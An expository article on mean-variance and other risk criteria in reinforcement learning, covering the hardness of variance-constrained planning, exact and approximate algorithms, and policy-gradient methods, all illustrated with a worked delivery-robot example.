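# Mean-variance constraints and other measures of risk in reinforcement learning, and what they leave out morally

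## What does risk mean for an agent that learns from reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent may steer a robot, trade shares or run a factory process. Nearly all such agents aim for the highest average total reward. Results can vary widely even when the average is high, and some can be very bad, so for about fifty years some researchers have looked for agents that also keep their results steady, or at least avoid very bad ones. One prominent approach requires the total reward to have a high enough mean, a low enough variance, or both. This requirement is called a mean-variance constraint.

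The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a loop. At each step the agent observes its state (where it is and what is around it), picks an action, receives a reward in the form of a single number, and moves to a new state. The new state is partly random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and it may be deterministic or random. In reinforcement learning the agent does not know the probabilities beforehand and has to find a good policy by acting. The designer, however, has to set the rewards, such as the number assigned to a late parcel.

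The return is the total reward that the agent collects in one run:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less unless γ is 1. Two runs of the same policy can produce different returns, so the return is a random quantity whose distribution depends on the policy. The expected return J is the mean of that distribution, and the return variance V is the average squared distance of the return from J. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) uses the same letters. The square root of V, the standard deviation, is often easier to read because it has the same units as the reward.

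Take a delivery robot that has to choose between two routes. Route A brings a return of 10 for certain. Route B brings 20 with probability 0.9 and minus 30 with probability 0.1. For route A, J is 10 and V is 0. For route B:

J = 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−30) = 15

V = 0.9 × (20 − 15)² + 0.1 × (−30 − 15)² = 22.5 + 202.5 = 225

The standard deviation is 15, as large as the mean, and the one bad trip in ten accounts for nine tenths of the variance.

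An agent that maximises J takes route B. It would rank a certain 15, or a coin flip between 1,015 and minus 985, equally with route B, because all three have the same mean. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, call this approach risk-neutral and say that a key limitation is that it ignores everything but the mean. The traditional alternative in engineering is to plan for the worst case, which here means taking route A, even if the bad trip happened only once in a million. Most methods called "risk-averse" lie between these two.

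How much the spread matters depends largely on how often the robot makes the trip. Over 100 trips, route B has an expected total of 1,500 against 1,000 for route A, and the chance that it earns less than route A is below one in a thousand if the trips' outcomes are independent. On a single trip, that chance is one in ten. Buffet and colleagues therefore recommend penalising variability when an agent will use its policy only a few times. Variability also matters over many runs if one bad run can do lasting damage. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, give the example of a factory policy with high average quality that occasionally drives the process into an unstable region, ruining material and equipment.

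### Chance in the world and ignorance of the model

So far we have assumed that the robot's designer knows the odds exactly. In practice, the 0.1 would be an estimate from past trips and could be wrong. Tamar and colleagues call this parametric uncertainty. Inherent uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when every probability is known. Many recent papers call the first kind "epistemic" and the second "aleatoric", from the Latin for dice. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning to random rewards, random transitions and the randomness of the policy itself.

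A small change to the example pulls the two apart. Suppose the designer thinks that route B's failure rate is either 0 or 0.2, and finds both equally likely. The overall chance of a bad trip is still 0.1, so a single trip still has a mean of 15 and a variance of 225. That variance now has two parts:

- If the rate is 0, the return is 20 for certain. If the rate is 0.2, the return has a mean of 10 and a variance of 400. The average of the two variances, 0 and 400, is 200, and this is the inherent part.
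- The two means, 20 and 10, differ from each other, and their variance is 25. This is the parametric part.

If the robot makes 100 trips, the inherent part of the variance in its average return per trip shrinks from 200 to 2, because good and bad luck average out. The parametric part stays at 25, because the same unknown rate governs every trip. More trips reduce it only to the extent that the designer learns from them.

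In *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) describe an experiment for each kind of variance. Inherent variance, which they call internal, is the spread in returns when the same policy is run many times from the same state in a perfectly known model. Parametric variance is the spread in predictions when a separate model is built from each of many data sets. They applied this distinction to a mail-order firm that had to decide which of its roughly 1.72 million customers should receive each new catalogue. With that many customers, chance differences between individuals average out, so Mannor and colleagues conclude that the firm need only consider parametric variance. They divided the firm's records into segments and estimated long-run profit from each. With 0.66 million transactions per segment, the estimates had a standard deviation of 6.4%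 of the overall figure, and with 16 million it was still 2.9%.

The owner of a single delivery robot is in nearly the opposite position, which is the one mean-variance methods mainly address. Tamar and colleagues say explicitly that they measure risk over inherent uncertainty and rely on learning to reduce parametric uncertainty. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise defines risk as the likelihood and size of bad effects that arise from inherent uncertainty in the environment.

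A separate branch of research applies the same tools to uncertainty about the model itself. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) brings much of this work into one framework. It treats the transition probabilities as random, computes the expected return under each possible model, and measures risk over those expected returns. For the robot with the uncertain failure rate, route B's expected returns are 20 and 10, and the possible loss of 30 has been averaged into them. A planner who guards against the worst model would therefore be indifferent between the two routes, since route B's worst expected return equals route A's certain 10. This should alarm anyone who must avoid losing 30 on a single trip, and it is a good reason to ask which uncertainty any "risk-averse" method covers.

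The meaning of risk is not always obvious. Panda and colleagues set out to penalise return variance, but they estimate it from how much the agent's value estimates fluctuate during learning, or from how much several copies of those estimates disagree when each learns from a random half of the data. These measures seem closer to parametric uncertainty than to the spread of returns, and the convergence proof requires the estimate only to be bounded, not accurate. The resulting policies were still steadier, and in a case study on manufacturing high-temperature superconductors, the standard deviation of the return fell by 63%.

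### How variance came to stand for risk

The habit of equating risk with variance comes from finance. In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) rejected the rule that an investor should maximise expected return. Investors diversify, and he thought they were right to, but the rule never favours diversification. An investor who follows it puts all the money into the security with the highest expected return, and if two securities tie, any split between them is equally good.

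Over 100 trips the robot's luck evens out, but Markowitz argued that spreading money over many securities with the same high expected return won't bring the actual yield close to the expected one in the same way, because the returns are too intercorrelated. Sixty railway shares, for example, make a poorly diversified portfolio because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. (A fleet of delivery robots has the same problem if one snowstorm blocks route B for all of them.) The investor should therefore treat expected return as good and variance of return as bad, and choose among the "efficient" portfolios, which have the least variance for a given expected return or more, and the most expected return for a given variance or less.

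Markowitz's argument for variance was modest. He remarked that if "variance of return" replaced "risk" in financial writing, usually "little change of apparent meaning would result". That observation about how people used a word does not establish that variance measures what they feared. Markowitz also thought the mean-variance rule more plausible for investment than for speculation, since a taste for gambling may depend on how lopsided the distribution of returns is, which neither the mean nor the variance measures.

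Markowitz's investor chooses once, but an agent in a Markov decision process chooses at every step. The rewards along a run depend on one another, because early bad luck changes which states come later, so adding up their individual variances doesn't give the variance of the total. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, supplied a formula for the variance of the discounted sum of rewards, and noted that practitioners in several fields cared about this variance as well as the mean. Some earlier work had used variance only to break ties between policies with equal means.

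The formula rests on the same split as the calculation with the uncertain failure rate: the variance of the means plus the mean of the variances. Write J(s) and V(s) for the mean and variance of the return from state s onward, and s′ for the next state. For a fixed policy,

V(s) = variance of [r + γJ(s′)] + γ² × average of V(s′)

where both the variance and the average run over the possible next states. The first term is the uncertainty that the next step will resolve, and the second is whatever remains after it, shrunk by the discount. There is one such equation for each state. Once J is known the equations are linear in V, so a computer can solve them together.

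Sobel's numerical example is a gamble much like the robot's. The discount factor is 0.5. The agent can take a reward of 1.5 at every step, for a return of 3 with no variance. Or it can wait and earn nothing, with a 0.2 chance at each step of moving to a state that gives a reward of 10 at every step for ever. Waiting has an expected return of 10/3 and a variance of about 13.9, of which 11.1 comes from the next step and 2.8 from everything after it. An agent that maximises J waits, accepting a standard deviation of 3.7 for an extra third of a unit on average.

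The formula evaluates a policy already chosen. Finding the best policy is much harder, because dynamic programming, the standard step-by-step method, stops working when the objective includes variance. According to Wang and Chapman, Matthias Heger introduced mean-variance and several related criteria to machine learning a decade later, in 1994. Researchers are still deriving new formulas to answer Sobel's question. *Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR* (2026) derives the exact return variance for linear-quadratic control, a textbook model in which a system responds linearly to its controls and the penalty grows with the square of the error.

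### Two classes of risk proxy

A risk proxy is any number that a designer computes from the distribution of outcomes and uses to represent risk in the agent's objective. Variance is only one example. Risk itself is a broader notion. Wang and Chapman, for instance, adopt the International Organization for Standardization's definition, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which does not specify how to quantify the effect.

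In *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) sort the common proxies for risk into two classes. A measure of variability, such as the variance, describes how spread out the outcomes are, so adding a constant to every outcome leaves it unchanged. A risk measure describes how bad the outcomes are and falls by that constant, so no proxy can belong to both classes. (Luo and colleagues write their axioms for losses, so in their paper a risk measure rises by the constant.) The proxies they discuss in both classes are law-invariant, meaning they depend only on the probability distribution of the return. Two policies with the same return distribution therefore get the same value, however differently they behave.

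Suppose the robot's owner adds a flat bonus of 40 to every trip. Route B now returns 60 or 10, and its variance is still 225. By that measure it is exactly as risky as before, although its worst result now matches what route A used to return. The size of the worst possible loss, a simple risk measure, falls from 30 to minus 10, so even the worst result is now a gain. More refined risk measures, such as those built on conditional value at risk (CVaR, the average return in the worst given fraction of cases), change by the same 40. A manufacturer who needs every part to come out alike has reason to watch the variance, which the bonus leaves unchanged. But the bonus solves the problem for an owner who could not absorb a loss of 30.

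## How is a bound on mean and variance stated, and why is it hard to solve exactly?

The owner of the delivery robot can ask for a high J and a low V in several ways. Tamar and colleagues list four that people use in practice:

- maximise J, provided that V stays at or below a cap
- minimise V, provided that J reaches a floor
- maximise the Sharpe ratio, J/√V
- maximise J − c√V, where the designer picks the weight c beforehand

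*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) describes a case that suits the cap, in which a manufacturer wants to deposit as much material as possible on each component while keeping the components alike. The Sharpe ratio comes from finance, where mutual funds report it every year. It works poorly when a safe option exists. Route B has a ratio of 15/15 = 1, but route A has no variance and so an infinite ratio. Tamar and colleagues therefore have to assume that V never comes close to zero.

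Many papers replace the standard deviation in the last form with the variance and maximise J − λV. The robot then prefers route B whenever λ is below 1/45 (with the standard deviation, whenever c is below 1/3). The variance is easier to handle mathematically, but λ depends on the units of reward. An owner who switches from dollars to cents has to divide λ by 100 to keep the same preferences, while c does not change.

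### Choosing a route at random

Suppose the owner caps V at 100. Route B is then out, and a robot that has to commit to one route takes A, with a J of 10. A robot that may randomise can do better. If it takes route B with probability p, then

J = 10 + 5p

V = 250p − 25p²

The cap allows p to rise to about 0.417, which brings J to about 12.1. If the constraint is instead that J must be at least 12, a fixed choice has to be route B, with a variance of 225, but randomising with p = 0.4 meets this floor with a variance of 96. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use an equally small example to prove the general point that allowing randomisation never hurts under these constraints and sometimes strictly helps.

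The variance is 100 only until the robot draws its route. If it draws B, the remaining variance is 225, more than twice the cap, and a robot that applied the cap again at that point would not take that route. Researchers call it time inconsistency when a plan that was optimal at the start stops being optimal partway through, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

Maximising J − λV never requires such a draw, because the objective curves upwards when plotted against p and so is always highest at p = 0 or p = 1. Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, show that mixing any two policies traces a piece of a parabola in the plane of J and V, and that some policy without randomisation always maximises J − λV. A designer who replaces the cap with a fixed penalty on variance therefore cannot recover the mixture with p = 0.417 with any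 λ. The robot switches from always taking B to always taking A as λ rises past 1/45.

To study how hard these problems are, Mannor and Tsitsiklis turn them into a yes-or-no question: given a floor on J and a cap on V, does any policy satisfy both? A program that can answer this can also find the best J under a cap by binary search. With V capped at 100, the best J lies between 10 and 15. The search tests floors of 12.5 (no), 11.25 (yes), 11.875 (yes) and 12.1875 (no), halving the range each time, and ten tests narrow it to a width of about 0.005. To find the least V above a floor, the search fixes the floor and varies the cap.

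### Why dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming finds the best action for every state at the last step, then for every state at the step before, and so on back to the start. This is fast because it relies on the best way to continue from a state being the same however the agent got there, which isn't true when the objective includes variance.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a two-step example. At the start the agent can stop with nothing, or it can accept a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it accepts, it then chooses a second reward, again 0 or 1. The designer allows no variance at all. An agent that cannot recall its first reward has to stop at once, because nothing it does later can cancel the first variation. An agent that can recall it takes 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so its return is always 1. (This does mean turning down a free reward after good luck.)

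The formula for the variance shows what goes wrong. Write W for the return and E for an average over runs:

V = E[W²] − (E[W])²

The term E[W²] is easy to handle. For the robot it is 100 for route A and 450 for route B, so a mixture has the weighted average 100(1 − p) + 450p. Squaring E[W], however, makes each possible run's contribution depend on the others. In the two-step example, 0 is the right choice after a 1 only because the agent would have taken 1 after a 0. How good an action is therefore depends on what the policy would have done in a course of events that can no longer happen. Remembering the rewards so far does not by itself remove this difficulty.

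In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) study dynamic programming with a fixed number of steps, no discounting and no information added to the state. They show that it can compute the variance of a given policy's return exactly, much as Sobel's equations do. But when it searches for the best policy, it can exactly optimise only the mean and a family of exponential averages.

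*Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) makes step-by-step planning valid again by treating the whole probability distribution over the agent's possible situations as the state. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, consider the resulting computation intractable because each such state is a point in a continuous space with many dimensions.

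### A hardness proof from a number puzzle

Perhaps some cleverer method avoids all this. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that a method that is fast on every problem is very unlikely to exist. They start from a puzzle called subset sum, which in their version asks whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same total. Nobody knows a fast method for long lists of large numbers. They then show how to turn any such list into a decision process. For the list 1, 2, 3 it works as follows:

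1. With probability 1/2 the run ends immediately, with a return of 0.
2. Otherwise the agent passes through three states, one for each number. In the first it has to take a reward of either 1 or −1, in the second 2 or −2, and in the third 3 or −3.

Half of all runs return 0, so a policy has a variance of 0 only if the other half return 0 too. The rewards 1, 2 and −3 do this, and they give a solution to the puzzle, with 1 and 2 in one group and 3 in the other. For the list 1, 2, 4, every choice of signs gives an odd total, so no policy has a variance of 0, and the lowest possible variance is 1/4.

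A fast method for the yes/no question about J and V would therefore quickly solve every subset-sum puzzle and every other problem in the class called NP, which is what "NP-hard" means. Unless P = NP, no such method exists. Randomising does not help, because the return has to be 0 however the draws turn out. Maximising J alone in the same process is trivial, since the agent takes the positive reward every time.

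The proof covers agents that remember everything, and also agents that see only the time, the current state and the running total of their rewards. For agents that see only the time and the state, Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is *strongly* NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers are small. This second proof uses no rewards larger than 1 and encodes a logic puzzle in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, for example "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

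The process either ends immediately with a return of 0 or sends the agent to a random clause. There the agent picks one of the three statements as the one that holds, and receives 1 if that statement makes its variable true and −1 if it makes it false. It then moves to a state for that variable, where it has to cancel the reward with the opposite one. An agent that sees its running total can always do this, even if the puzzle has no solution. An agent that sees only the state has to take the same reward there whichever clause it came from, so in effect it gives the variable the same truth value in every clause.

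Forgetful agents get worse results and pose a harder planning problem, so Mannor and Tsitsiklis see no reason to consider them further. But reinforcement learning often trains such agents. The policies of Tamar and colleagues, for example, choose an action from the current state alone.

An agent that can randomise its actions needs to know only the time, the state and the running total of its rewards. Without randomisation, it can also gain from remembering events unrelated to its rewards, because it can use them as a source of randomness, for example by taking a risky action only if an improbable one of these events happened earlier.

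These results assume a fixed number of steps. Piribauer and colleagues study runs that last until the agent reaches a target, with rewards that are never negative, and ask whether the best J − λV exceeds a given threshold. They prove that this problem is EXPTIME-hard, so the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case, whether or not P = NP. The best policy has to track its total reward so far up to some bound, after which it collects as little further reward as it can. They also found that the problem is easier if variance only breaks ties among the policies with the highest J. An algorithm can then find the best policy in polynomial time, and that policy needs neither memory nor randomisation.

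### Exact and approximate algorithms

The subset-sum puzzle is hard only when the numbers are large. Sixty numbers allow about 10¹⁸ choices of sign, too many to try one by one. But if none of the numbers exceeds 100, the running total stays between −6,000 and 6,000, so a program needs to track at most 12,001 totals. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use the same observation for mean-variance problems. They add the running total of rewards to the state and work with the probability of each combination of time, state, total and action. These probabilities must satisfy linear equations, because the probability of being in a state at a given time must equal the total probability of arriving there.

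E[W] is the sum of each possible final total times its probability, and E[W²] is the sum of each squared total times its probability. Both are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, can handle them. If the rewards are whole numbers, it can determine exactly whether a policy exists with, for example, a J of 12 and a V of at most 100. With J fixed at 12, V is at most 100 when E[W²] is at most 12² + 100 = 244.

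The running time is pseudopolynomial, meaning that it grows as a power of the size of the rewards, not of the number of digits needed to write them down. A process with rewards in the millions can therefore be impractical to solve even though its description fits on a page.

Setting a floor on J rather than an exact value makes the problem difficult because the set of achievable pairs of J and V need not be convex, so a point halfway between two achievable pairs may not be achievable. Tamar and colleagues illustrate this with an eight-state process in which the agent twice chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of −1. Without randomising, it gets a total of −2, 0 or 2, with no variance. To get a J between these values, it has to randomise, which introduces variance. For example, the lowest variance for a J of 1 is 1.

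A search that improves a policy by small steps can get stuck on such a bump. Suppose the designer wants the least variance with a J of at least 0.5, and the search has reached a policy that takes 1 at the first step and takes 1 with probability 0.25 at the second. Its J is 0.5 and its V is 0.75. Every small change either lowers J below 0.5 or raises the variance, so the search stops there, even though taking 1 at both steps would give a J of 2 and no variance.

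Mannor and Tsitsiklis avoid this problem by dividing the range of J into narrow intervals. For each interval, a linear program finds the lowest E[W²], and the algorithm subtracts the square of the highest J in the interval to estimate the least variance. For the two routes and the interval from 12 to 12.1, the lowest E[W²] is 240, so the estimate is 240 − 146.4 = 93.6, while the true least variance is 96. Intervals a tenth as wide give 95.8. The algorithm takes the lowest estimate among the intervals at or above the floor. If the rewards are not whole numbers, it first rounds them down to multiples of a small unit, which changes the return by at most one unit per step.

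The guarantee allows small errors in both the variance and the floor. Where the least variance climbs steeply as the floor rises, the answer can therefore be far from the least variance at the requested floor. Mannor and Tsitsiklis left open whether a pseudopolynomial algorithm can do better. Even with no constraint on J, they had a pseudopolynomial algorithm for deciding whether some policy keeps V below a given number only when that number is 0.

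### Policy iteration with a frozen mean

Another line of work, much of it by Li Xia, drops the cap and the floor and maximises J − λV by a version of policy iteration. Ordinary policy iteration evaluates the current policy, switches to whichever actions look better in the light of that evaluation, and repeats. With variance in the objective this breaks down, because each switch also changes the mean from which the variance is measured. The remedy is to hold the mean still. For any fixed number y,

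average of (W − y)² = V + (J − y)²

If y equals the mean J, this is the variance, and for any other y it is larger. So the algorithm sets y to the mean of the current policy, finds the policy that does best with y fixed, then updates y and repeats. Fixing y can overstate the variance of a new policy but never understate it, so any improvement the algorithm finds is also an improvement under the true variance.

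The algorithm can miss improvements, though. With λ = 0.021, the true scores of the two routes are 10 for route A and 15 − 0.021 × 225 = 10.275 for route B, so B is better. But if the algorithm starts from A, then y is 10, and B appears to score only 15 − 0.021 × (225 + 25) = 9.75. The algorithm therefore stays with A, although it would have stayed with B if it had started there.

*Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance* (Xia, 2020) presents such an algorithm for processes that never end. The algorithm reaches a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve, and it reaches the global optimum if all policies have the same mean. But Xia uses per-step reward variance, the spread of single rewards around their long-run average, which can differ greatly from the variance of the return. Rewards that alternate between 0 and 2 have a per-step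 variance of 1, yet their sum over any even number of steps is certain. Tamar and colleagues chose not to use this measure because it ignores how rewards follow one another within a run. Per-step variance is arguably the right choice for Xia's own example, the use of storage to smooth wind power, since the grid has to handle the power that arrives at each moment. Per-step variance also makes planning easier, because the agent does not need to track its running total of rewards.

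Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, removed the dependence on the starting point for the same kind of variance. Their algorithm fixes y at various values and uses each result to rule out many policies at once. By the formula above, the best policy for a given y is at least as good as every policy whose mean is at least as close to y. In the example, with y fixed at 12.5, route B scores about 10.14 and route A about 9.87, so B is the best policy for that y. Because B's mean is 2.5 away from y, no policy with a mean between 10 and 15 can beat it, and that range covers every policy in the example. In general the algorithm needs more rounds, but it finds the global optimum after a finite number.

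Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, solved a narrower problem exactly for the variance of a discounted return. The designer prescribes the expected return from every state, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the least variance among those that match. Once the means are fixed, V is the only unknown in Sobel's formula. It then behaves like an ordinary discounted sum with γ² in place of γ, so standard policy iteration can minimise it. But the designer has to know a suitable mean for every state, and if the means are badly chosen, no policy matches them. *A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (2022) avoids prescribed means by again holding y fixed, but its value-iteration method guarantees only a local optimum.

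Xia and Yu extended the frozen-mean method to the variance of the whole return over a fixed number of steps, the problem that Mannor and Tsitsiklis had proved hard. Their agent tracks the gap between the target y and the rewards collected so far, and at the end it incurs a penalty of λ times the square of the remaining gap. For a fixed y, dynamic programming solves this exactly, and the best policy needs no randomisation, although it does depend on past rewards. The right y must still be found, and the best score as a function of y can have several peaks. Xia and Yu's algorithm is guaranteed to reach one of them, and it reaches the highest under a condition that choosing a portfolio over several periods meets. In their experiments, the algorithm found the global optimum for portfolios and for controlling a queue, but only local optima for managing an inventory.

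These results are consistent with the hardness proofs, because the number of running totals can still grow very quickly, but they suggest that the running total is the most useful thing to add to an agent's state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a version of it, which they call stock, and show that dynamic programming then works for many objectives besides the mean. They also built stock into a neural-network agent that plays the video game Pong. By changing the stock at the start of a game, they could make a single trained agent aim for different final scores.

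Other recent exact results depend on special structure. *Minimizing Volatility* (2026) minimises the long-run variance of a quantity whose allowed range depends on its previous value. It splits the problem into ordinary decision processes, one for each target value, and in each the best policy steers towards a constant. Linear-quadratic control can be hard to solve even though its variance has an exact formula. In *Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR*, Teng, Wang and Gao (2026) minimise a weighted sum of mean cost and variance, which is a non-convex problem. The properties that let gradient methods find the global optimum for the mean alone no longer hold, and their algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a point where the slope of a modified objective is zero.

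## How does policy search find a policy that respects the bound?

The exact algorithms assume that the designer knows every probability in the decision process, but policy search does not. It starts with a policy that has adjustable parameters, tries the policy out, and changes the parameters in the direction that appears better from the results. A neural network can have millions of parameters, but the delivery robot needs only one, θ. The robot takes route B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which rises from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped curve as θ increases.

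A policy gradient method estimates how steeply the objective rises with each parameter (the gradient) and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that increases the objective. Tamar and colleagues worked out how to do this when the objective includes V, and a lot of later work responds to the difficulties they met.

### The gradient of the variance

Tamar and colleagues consider tasks without discounting, in which every run ends when the agent reaches a particular state. Sobel's equations were solvable because of the discount factor. Tamar and colleagues show that a guaranteed end to the run serves just as well. If each reward depends only on the current state, then

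V(s) = variance of J(s′) + average of V(s′)

with J and V both 0 once the run has ended. If the model is known and small, a computer can solve these equations, differentiate the solution with respect to each parameter, and climb the exact gradient.

Otherwise the gradient has to come from sampled runs. The standard technique, the likelihood-ratio method, needs two numbers from each run: the return W and a score z. The score is a sum over the run's actions, and each action contributes the derivative of the logarithm of its probability under the policy. A positive z means that raising θ would make this run more likely. With E again standing for an average over runs,

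gradient of J = E[Wz]

The gradient estimate does not include the transition probabilities, because the policy's parameters affect only the agent's own choices. The agent can therefore compute the estimate without knowing how its surroundings work.

Suppose the robot currently tosses a coin, so p is 0.5. Then z is 0.5 for route B and −0.5 for route A, and the average of Wz is 0.5 × 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.25. Since V is E[W²] − J², its gradient is

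gradient of V = E[W²z] − 2J × (gradient of J)

For the robot, the derivative of the variance with respect to θ is 87.5 − 2 × 12.5 × 1.25 = 56.25. The derivative of the mean is 1.25, so raising θ a little increases the variance 45 times as fast as the mean.

### Why a single run is not enough

The last term of this formula, J times its own gradient, is hard to estimate from a single run. W is an unbiased estimate of J, and Wz is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J, but their product is a biased estimate of J times its gradient because both depend on the same random outcomes. If the agent uses this product, its estimate of the gradient of V is W²z − 2W²z = −W²z. For the robot, this averages −87.5, while the true value is 56.25. A robot that used this estimate to reduce its variance would shift towards route B. Tamar and colleagues compare the difficulty to estimating a variance from one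 observation.

The remedy is double sampling, which runs the same policy twice and uses one run to estimate J and the other to estimate its gradient. In *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2018) considered this impossible without a simulator that can produce at least two next states from the same state and action. Luo and colleagues disagree, and point out that being able to sample many whole runs under one policy is enough. That seems right for most simulated tasks, but an agent that changes its policy after every run still needs another method.

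Tamar and colleagues use running estimates. Their objective is J minus a penalty for exceeding the cap b on the variance:

J − λ × max(0, V − b)²

The agent keeps an estimate J̃ of the mean and an estimate Ṽ of the variance, and after each run it does the following:

1. It moves J̃ a fraction α of the way towards W.
2. It moves Ṽ a fraction α of the way towards W² − J̃².
3. It adds β × [W − 2λ × max(0, Ṽ − b) × (W² − 2J̃W)] × z to θ.

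(In the published update the last bracket reads W² − 2J̃. This must be a misprint, since the paper's own gradient formula requires the extra W, and its update for the Sharpe ratio includes it.)

J̃ comes mostly from earlier runs, so it is nearly independent of the luck in the latest one. But those runs used slightly different policies, so the policy has to change slowly enough for the estimates to stay accurate. Both step sizes shrink over time, but the policy's step size, β, has to shrink faster than the estimates' step size, α, so that β/α tends to 0. For example, at the k-th run α could be 1/k^0.6 and β could be 1/k, which makes α about 250 times β after a million runs. The policy then barely changes in the time the estimates take to adjust, so they are almost exact for the current policy.

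Tamar and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and for a fixed λ, the parameters converge to a local optimum of the penalised objective. Given the hardness results, no fast method could guarantee finding the global optimum on every problem.

They tested the algorithm on a simple portfolio of two assets. One pays fixed interest and can be sold at any time. The other pays a variable rate, locks the money up for a fixed period, and may default. At each step the investor either puts a fixed fraction of the available cash into the locked asset or does nothing. The policy that maximised the mean alone took more risk and earned more than the policy with its variance capped at 20. The policy that maximised the Sharpe ratio almost never bought the locked asset, which led Tamar and colleagues to suggest that other measures of risk might be more prudent. This may have happened because the ratio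 favours options with almost no variance, such as route A.

### A penalty or a price

The squared penalty determines which policies the search can find. A fixed weight λ on variance can never lead the robot to p = 0.417, the best mixture when V is capped at 100. J − λV has zero slope there only when λ is about 0.0218, and with that weight the mixture is the worst policy available, because J − λV rises on both sides of it.

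The squared penalty is zero below the cap and then rises ever more steeply, so the objective has its peak just above the cap:

| λ | p | J | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.466 | 12.33 | 111.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.422 | 12.11 | 101.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.418 | 12.09 | 100.1 |

The policy always exceeds the cap slightly, by an amount roughly proportional to 1/λ. Tamar and colleagues therefore suggest solving the problem for a modest λ, then raising λ and solving it again, starting from the previous solution.

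The main alternative, taken from constrained optimisation, is to use the Lagrangian J − λ(V − b) and adjust λ during learning, raising it while V is above the cap b and lowering it while V is below. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, argue for learning λ because a designer is more likely to know how much variance is acceptable than the ideal trade-off between variance and mean. They prove convergence to a local saddle point, where no small change of policy raises the Lagrangian, no change of λ lowers it, and the variance is within the cap.

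The two-route problem has no such point. A robot that improves its policy in small steps keeps to route B until λ passes 0.025, then switches to route A until λ drops below 0.02, and then repeats the cycle. λ rises on route B because the variance there, 225, is above the cap, and it falls on route A because the variance there is 0. If λ changes in proportion to the gap between V and the cap, the robot spends about 44% of its time on route B. Its variance then averages 100 over the two phases, but a trip picked at random from the whole cycle has a variance of 106 because the two phases also have different means.

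*Risk-Sensitive Deep RL* (2020) goes further and claims that the gap between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version vanishes as training continues, even though the problem is not convex. The proof measures progress towards a saddle point, so it doesn't cover tasks without one. In larger tasks, the difference between using a penalty and using a Lagrange multiplier may matter less, because many policies can lie between the safest and the most profitable. A designer can also train a policy at each of several multiplier values and keep the best one that respects the bound.

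### Two ways round double sampling

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh's algorithms are actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of how well the policy does from each state. Their critic estimates the mean of the discounted return and the mean of its square, which together give the variance. The gradient of the variance is harder to estimate. With discounting, it depends on how the expected return changes at every state, and estimating it would require samples from two different distributions of states.

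The algorithm estimates the slope of the Lagrangian without using a formula for it. It runs two simulations of the policy in which every parameter differs by a small random nudge, up or down. Dividing the change in the Lagrangian by the nudge to one parameter gives an estimate of the slope for that parameter. The other nudges also affect this estimate, but their effects cancel on average because their signs are random. For a policy with 1,000 parameters, nudging one parameter at a time would take 2,000 simulations, while this method takes two for any number of parameters. A second version draws the nudges from a normal distribution.

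The algorithm updates the critic fastest, then the policy, and λ slowest. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh tested it on simulated traffic signals to make delays more predictable, with a cost that depended on the number of vehicles in the road network. The risk-sensitive versions had a higher average cost but a lower variance than the ordinary ones.

Liu and colleagues object that such step sizes are hard to tune and that the proofs describe only what happens in the limit. Their own method rests on an identity from convex analysis, known as Fenchel duality:

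x² = the largest value of 2xy − y² over all y

For x = 5, the choice y = 5 gives 25 and y = 4 gives 24. The objective J − λV contains the awkward term λJ². Replacing J² by 2yJ − y² turns the search for the best policy into a search for the best policy and the best y together. (Liu and colleagues first combine J with the square, which shifts y by a constant but changes nothing else.) For a fixed y, the part that depends on the policy is now a plain average over runs:

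E[W − λW² + 2λyW]

Its gradient can be estimated from a single run, because no product of two averages remains. The best y is J, so the algorithm moves y slightly towards the observed returns and then takes a step in θ. Xia and Yu hold the mean fixed in much the same way, except that they solve the whole planning problem exactly for each y. Both methods share the weakness that where the search ends can depend on where it starts.

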